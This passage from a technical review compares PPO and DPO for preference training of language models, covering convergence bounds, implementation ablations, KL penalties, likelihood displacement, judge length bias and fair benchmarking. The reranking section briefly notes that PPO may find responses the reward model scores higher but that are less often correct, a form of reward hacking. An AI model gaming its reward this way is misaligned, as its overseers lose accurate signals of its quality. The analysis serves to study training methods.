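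The theoretical analysis in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead finds that the quality of the preferred responses largely determines how well DPO does, and that the rejected ones matter less. DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data, so adding high-scoring samples should help. But Tang and colleagues found, using pairs written entirely by a strong policy, that good responses are not enough by themselves. Such pairs may fall short because they lack rejected responses from the policy being trained, which mattered more than preferred ones in the experiments in *WPO* (2024).

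The timing of relabeling also matters. Tang and colleagues' relabeled pairs lost most of their value when shuffled, so a single round of relabeling, with all the responses from the starting model, should capture less of the benefit than repeated rounds. This may partly explain why DPO stayed behind PPO in the experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues, who used a single round.

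## Optimization and implementation

Most of the theorems describe the exact solution of a training problem. Real training runs stop after a few passes over the data, and Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data experiment suggested that the path they take affects the result. Some of the measured gaps between PPO and DPO may therefore come from settings that no theorem covers, such as batch size.

### Convergence rates and real training runs

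Nika and colleagues also analyze algorithms that take $t$ gradient steps instead of solving each problem exactly. The table leaves out constants.

| Stage | Algorithm | Bound on the error after $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the reward model | Gradient descent | $(1-1/n)^t$ |
| Training the RLHF policy | A variant of natural policy gradient | $e^{-t}/\beta$ |
| DPO | Gradient descent | $\frac{1}{\beta}(1-\beta/n)^t$ |

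In reward fitting and DPO, every step uses all $n$ comparisons. With $n=60{,}908$, the size of the larger datasets of Ivison and colleagues, reward fitting needs about 61,000 steps to shrink its bound by a factor of $e$. For the same reduction, DPO needs about 609,000 steps at $\beta=0.1$ and 6.1 million at $\beta=0.01$, the value they used. They trained their reward model for one pass over the comparisons and their DPO policy for three.

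Because these are upper bounds, they don't show that real training fails to converge. The $1/n$ covers a worst case in which one comparison carries all the evidence about some direction in the parameters. The loss averages over $n$ comparisons, so its curvature in that direction is about $1/n$, and gradient descent moves along it slowly. If the evidence were spread evenly over $d$ directions, the number of steps would depend on $d$ rather than $n$. Real training also updates on small batches, which gives about 950 updates per pass through the data at a batch size of 64.

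The tenfold difference between DPO and reward fitting at $\beta=0.1$ also doesn't show that DPO trains more slowly. Suppose the policy and the reward share features, so that $\omega=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $\beta$ times the gradient with respect to $\omega$, and converting the step back to $\omega$ multiplies it by $\beta$ again. A DPO step of size $\eta/\beta^2$ therefore changes $\omega$ by the same amount as a reward-fitting step of size $\eta$. With these step sizes, the two procedures produce the same sequence of rewards, apart from the effect of the caps on parameter length. The DPO theorem already uses a step size of order $1/\beta^2$, so in this case the extra $\beta$ in its rate comes from the proof, not the algorithm.

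For the RLHF policy, the bound falls by a factor of $e$ at every step, however large $n$ is. But the algorithm in that theorem is very different from PPO. It computes the exact gradient, averaged over every possible response to each prompt, and multiplies it by a matrix built from the policy features. PPO estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled responses using a learned value model, and limits the size of each update.

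The theorem also requires the feature vectors of all prompt-response pairs to be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many features as pairs. That would make $d_P$ far larger than $n$, and the $d_P/(\beta n)$ bound that Nika and colleagues give for DPO with the same features would exceed the range of the reward. They nevertheless consider the condition mild because one can always construct such features.

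Training the policy is harder in practice than these bounds suggest. Under the bounds, it is the easy part of RLHF, since a dozen steps reduce the error more than 100,000-fold. But Ivison and colleagues report that generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. They also found that reusing each batch for several updates destabilized training, and that going through the prompts more than once sometimes made it collapse.

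### PPO settings that change the ranking

Xu and colleagues measured how much PPO depends on its implementation. They started from a basic version with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another.

- **Advantage normalization.** The advantage is how much better a token turned out than the value model expected. PPO rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of an update does not depend on the scale of the rewards.
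- **A larger batch.** Their default batch has 512 responses. If 2% of a model's programs are correct, 27% of batches of 64 contain no correct program at all, while a batch of 512 contains about ten on average.
- **A moving reference.** The reference model slowly follows the policy during training, as an exponential moving average, instead of staying at the SFT model.

The table shows how many points each change added, next to PPO's lead over iterative DPO on the same task. All models have 34 billion parameters except on HH-RLHF, where they have 7 billion.

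| Task | Advantage normalization | Larger batch | Moving reference | PPO's lead with all three | PPO's lead with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward score | +0.010 | 0.000 | +0.002 | +0.040 | +0.028 |
| APPS, introductory | +20.1 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +10.2 | −16.2 |
| APPS, interview | +9.0 | +3.2 | +3.4 | +8.7 | −6.9 |
| APPS, competition | +3.5 | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.4 | −2.6 |
| CodeContest | +7.7 | +4.2 | +1.8 | about +18 | about +4.5 |

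On APPS, whether PPO or DPO scores higher depends on PPO's settings. The basic version of PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from, so a comparison using that version would have favored DPO. Advantage normalization alone raised PPO's score by about twice its final lead over DPO.

On HH-RLHF, the three changes together added 0.012, and basic PPO was already 0.095 ahead of plain DPO. The changes therefore don't explain PPO's lead in dialogue. On CodeContest, basic PPO beat iterative DPO but not the SFT model. The leads on CodeContest are approximate because the ablation and the comparison with DPO scored the models slightly differently.

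The difference between code and dialogue probably comes from the reward. On APPS, PPO's reward was all or nothing, so most of the signal came from a few successes. A fitted reward model gives every response its own score, which makes small batches less noisy. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that PPO beat DPO with a batch size of 64. Xu and colleagues added the changes in a fixed order, so the size of each effect may depend on that order.

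Different teams use the name "PPO" for different algorithms. Ivison and colleagues compared their implementation with four other open ones on eight design choices, such as whether to normalize rewards and how to initialize the value model. Only advantage normalization appeared in all five, and it also mattered most in the ablations by Xu and colleagues.

Changes that speed up PPO training can also lower its scores. Ivison and colleagues generated responses in batches of 512 prompts while still updating on 64 at a time. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, a drop nearly as large as PPO's 0.7-point average lead over DPO. An earlier attempt at the same speedup had severely destabilized training because the value model did not learn fast enough to give useful estimates.

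### Reranking as a test of the optimizer

A simple way to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the optimizer is to skip PPO and use the reward model to rerank samples from the SFT model, as Rafailov and colleagues did for summaries. Ivison and colleagues reranked 16 responses to each test question, and the table compares the results with those of PPO policies trained against the same four reward models. The SFT model alone scored 46.0 on GSM and 5.0 on AlpacaEval 2.

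| Reward model | GSM, best of 16 | GSM, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best of 16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 60.5 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 67.5 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 31.6 |

On grade-school mathematics, using a reward model to rerank 16 samples from the SFT model gave accuracy 7.5 to 16 points higher than training with PPO on that reward model. This held for every reward model, so the PPO policies fell short of what their reward models made possible. Reranking can score 16 attempts at the test question itself, unlike a trained policy, so the shortfall is not purely a failure of optimization. PPO may also have found responses that score higher with the reward model but are less often correct.

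On AlpacaEval 2, PPO did better with all four. The suboptimality gap in the theorems is a single number, so it cannot show that an optimizer falls short on one skill and does well on another.

### The weight of the KL penalty

Nika and colleagues' bound for DPO has one term that grows with $\beta$, the loss in performance from staying near the reference policy, and another, $d_P/(\beta n)$, that shrinks with it. Balancing the two gives $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. For RLHF, the sampling term does not contain $\beta$, so they conclude that RLHF can set $\beta$ to 0.

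With $d_P=5{,}120$ and $n=60{,}908$, the best $\beta$ for DPO would be about 0.29, ignoring constants. Ivison and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs and chose 0.01. Xu and colleagues varied $\beta$ for both PPO and DPO, using a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and a 13-billion-parameter model on APPS.

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
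| HH-RLHF, DPO | not run | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| APPS, PPO | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| APPS, DPO | not run | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's result on HH-RLHF by 0.089, most of its 0.107 lead over DPO. PPO's worst result still beat DPO's best on both tasks, so within this range $\beta$ changes the size of the gap but not its sign. The range is narrow, though, and the smallest $\beta$ tested for DPO is five times the value Ivison and colleagues preferred.

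PPO also did well on HH-RLHF without a KL penalty, scoring only 0.013 below its default setting. This result counts against the coverage argument of Song and colleagues, in which the penalty keeps RLHF close to the labeled data. But PPO may stay close without the penalty because it limits the size of each update and because Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

Ivison and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ depends on the reward model. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, average performance dropped sharply as they lowered $\beta$. The 70-billion-parameter model tolerated lower values, and they used 0.0325 for it instead of 0.05. With both models, AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest $\beta$ while GSM scores fell, so the choice of $\beta$ partly determines which benchmarks PPO wins. They attribute the AlpacaEval result to GPT-4 having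 supplied both the training preferences and the AlpacaEval judgments, so optimizing harder against the reward model also raises AlpacaEval scores.

The moving reference in Xu and colleagues' PPO also weakens the penalty. If a trainer repeatedly solves the regularized problem exactly and makes each solution the new reference, the first solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and the second to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds, the policy is the one that a fixed reference would give at $\beta/k$. Updating the reference by a slow average has the same effect gradually. Their iterative DPO also updates its reference after each round, while plain DPO does not, so the same nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 gave the three methods different effective penalties.

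### When DPO lowers the probability of good answers

DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones, because its loss depends only on the difference between their log probabilities. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and ask where the lost probability goes.

One experiment reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contains a statement, and the model says whether it agrees. After a round of supervised training on the preferred answers, the model was trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and the results were averaged over ten such runs.

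| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred answer's probability | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
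| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yes" and "Yeah" |

When the two answers were close in meaning, training to prefer one often raised the probability of its opposite.

A language model has an output vector $w_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's score is the inner product of $w_z$ with the hidden vector $h$ that the network computes for the prompt. A DPO step on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $w_{y^+}-w_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the rejected one. The score of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to $\langle w_z,\; w_{y^+}-w_{y^-}\rangle$.

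Suppose that along one direction "No" has the value 1, "Never" has 2 and "Yes" has −1, and that the model gives them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the negative direction, because $1-2=-1$. After $h$ moves by −3, "No" is about 160 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the loss has fallen. But the probability of "Yes" has risen to 98%, and the probability of "No" has dropped to 2%.

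This experiment shows how ordinary training can lead DPO to favor unseen responses, a step missing from Xu and colleagues' claim that it does. It also shows why more labels of the same kind don't help, since comparing "No" with "Never" any number of times provides no judgment of "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how much displacement a training pair will cause. Let $S^+$ and $S^-$ be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over all the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. The score is

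$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \|S^+\|^2,$$

and it is high when the two responses look alike to the model. They tested it by training on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different scores. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred responses lost probability, and with the lowest scores they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, predicted almost nothing.

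The score also links displacement to response length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors are positive. If they all equaled the same positive number $c$, the score would be $c\,L^+(L^- - L^+)$, where $L^+$ and $L^-$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. This is positive when the rejected response is longer, so DPO should make good short answers less likely when the data pair them with bad long ones. In UltraFeedback, the highest-scoring pairs do often have longer rejected responses.

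### Displacement in safety training

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model being trained, used a judge model to mark refusals, and labeled refusals as preferred over answers. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, a general reward model chose between them. DPO on this data lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

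In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. The failure happened even though the training responses came from the starting model, the arrangement recommended on coverage grounds.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about equally well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A bound that only shrinks as $n$ grows can't explain why discarding at least 85% of the pairs improves the results. Many of the discarded pairs contain little information about refusing because a tie-breaker determined the preferred response, but breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

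Displacement could also explain the largest same-label gap in Xu and colleagues' study, PPO's 28-point lead over DPO in safety on SafeRLHF. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the same safety label closed 24 of those points, which Xu and colleagues credited to less label noise. But Razin and colleagues would expect these pairs to cause the most displacement, and removing them lowered PPO's safety rate. Displacement might also have contributed to DPO's meaningless programs on CodeContest, where a correct and an incorrect solution can share most of their text. Nobody has measured displacement in either experiment, so its role in both is still conjecture.

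PPO has some protection from this failure because it samples its own responses and the reward model can give bad ones low scores, a correction that DPO lacks. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often harmless on general chat data, since DPO usually improves instruction following there. Displacement is therefore a better explanation for gaps in safety than for PPO's one-point lead on UltraFeedback.

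### Length and the choice of judge

AI judges tend to favor long answers, so a method that produces longer answers can win even if they are no better. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but Xu and colleagues' GPT-4 prompt asked only which response was more helpful. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization comparison, changing the judge's prompt shifted the result by seven points and reversed which method won.

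Reinforcement learning lets developers correct for length by editing the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that are too long, but only if their original reward was positive. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO a reward of about −10 for any response cut off at the length limit. Such rules give PPO information that no labeler provided. DPO could use the same information only if developers changed its training pairs or its loss.

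The choice of judge can also determine which skills seem to improve. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained models on preferences labeled by existing reward models. When one of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench labeled the preferences, scores rose on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where AI judges compare answers, but fell on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response follows specific constraints.

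The scores in Ivison and colleagues' longer PPO run also peaked at different times, with IFEval highest after half a pass over the prompts, GSM after one, and AlpacaEval 2 at the end, after three. Stopping the run at a different point could therefore change which method scores higher.

Human raters are an imperfect check on the AI judge. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue comparison, people agreed with GPT-4's verdict on a pair of responses about 60% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance given three possible verdicts (a win for either side or a tie).

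### Unequal tuning

Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more than DPO. They gave PPO the three implementation changes and 5 to 16 passes over the prompts, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate, tried several batch sizes and trained for one or two passes. Their $\beta$ sweep covered both methods. The imbalance matters most on APPS, where PPO won only with the extra work and nobody made a comparable effort for iterative DPO.

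Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly. They tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL weights plus several batch sizes and training lengths for PPO. They ran these pilots on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. PPO's average lead was 0.65 points on those two datasets and 0.7 on the three they did not tune on, so the tuning doesn't seem to have favored either method.

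Much larger searches are possible. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* swept the settings of 16 RLHF algorithms on a standard benchmark. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in about 3,500 training runs, roughly 200 per algorithm, but at a single model size.

### What a fair test would hold equal

Both methods should learn from the same labels and prompts, and neither should use test results or hand-written rewards that the other can't. PPO generates new responses as part of its training, so the comparison should also include a version of DPO trained on new responses ranked by PPO's reward model. The difference between the two versions of DPO would measure how much the new responses help.

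An equal tuning budget for PPO and DPO can mean an equal number of runs or equal computing time. In Ivison and colleagues' setup, one PPO run with its reward model took about as long as nine DPO runs, enough to try every combination of three $\beta$ values and three learning rates. A careful study would report results under both budgets and use the same validation score to choose the final settings for both methods.

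**KL distance.** Training PPO and DPO with the same $\beta$ does not put them at the same KL distance from the reference policy, because neither method reaches its exact optimum and PPO's reference may move. The better approach is to train each method at several values of $\beta$, measure each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, and compare scores at equal divergence. Rafailov and colleagues did this for film reviews, and Tang and colleagues did it for online and offline training. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO this way.

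The benchmark studies provide limited evidence about how much results vary between runs. Xu and colleagues report 12.0% in one table and 12.8% in another for what looks like the same DPO run on APPS, a larger difference than any they found by changing $\beta$ for DPO. The half-point difference between Ivison and colleagues' two PPO runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. If that is right, detecting a 0.7-point gap 80% of the time would take about five runs per method. If the standard deviation is really 1 point, more than 30 would be needed. At three days per PPO run, five runs on one dataset would occupy their hardware for about two weeks.
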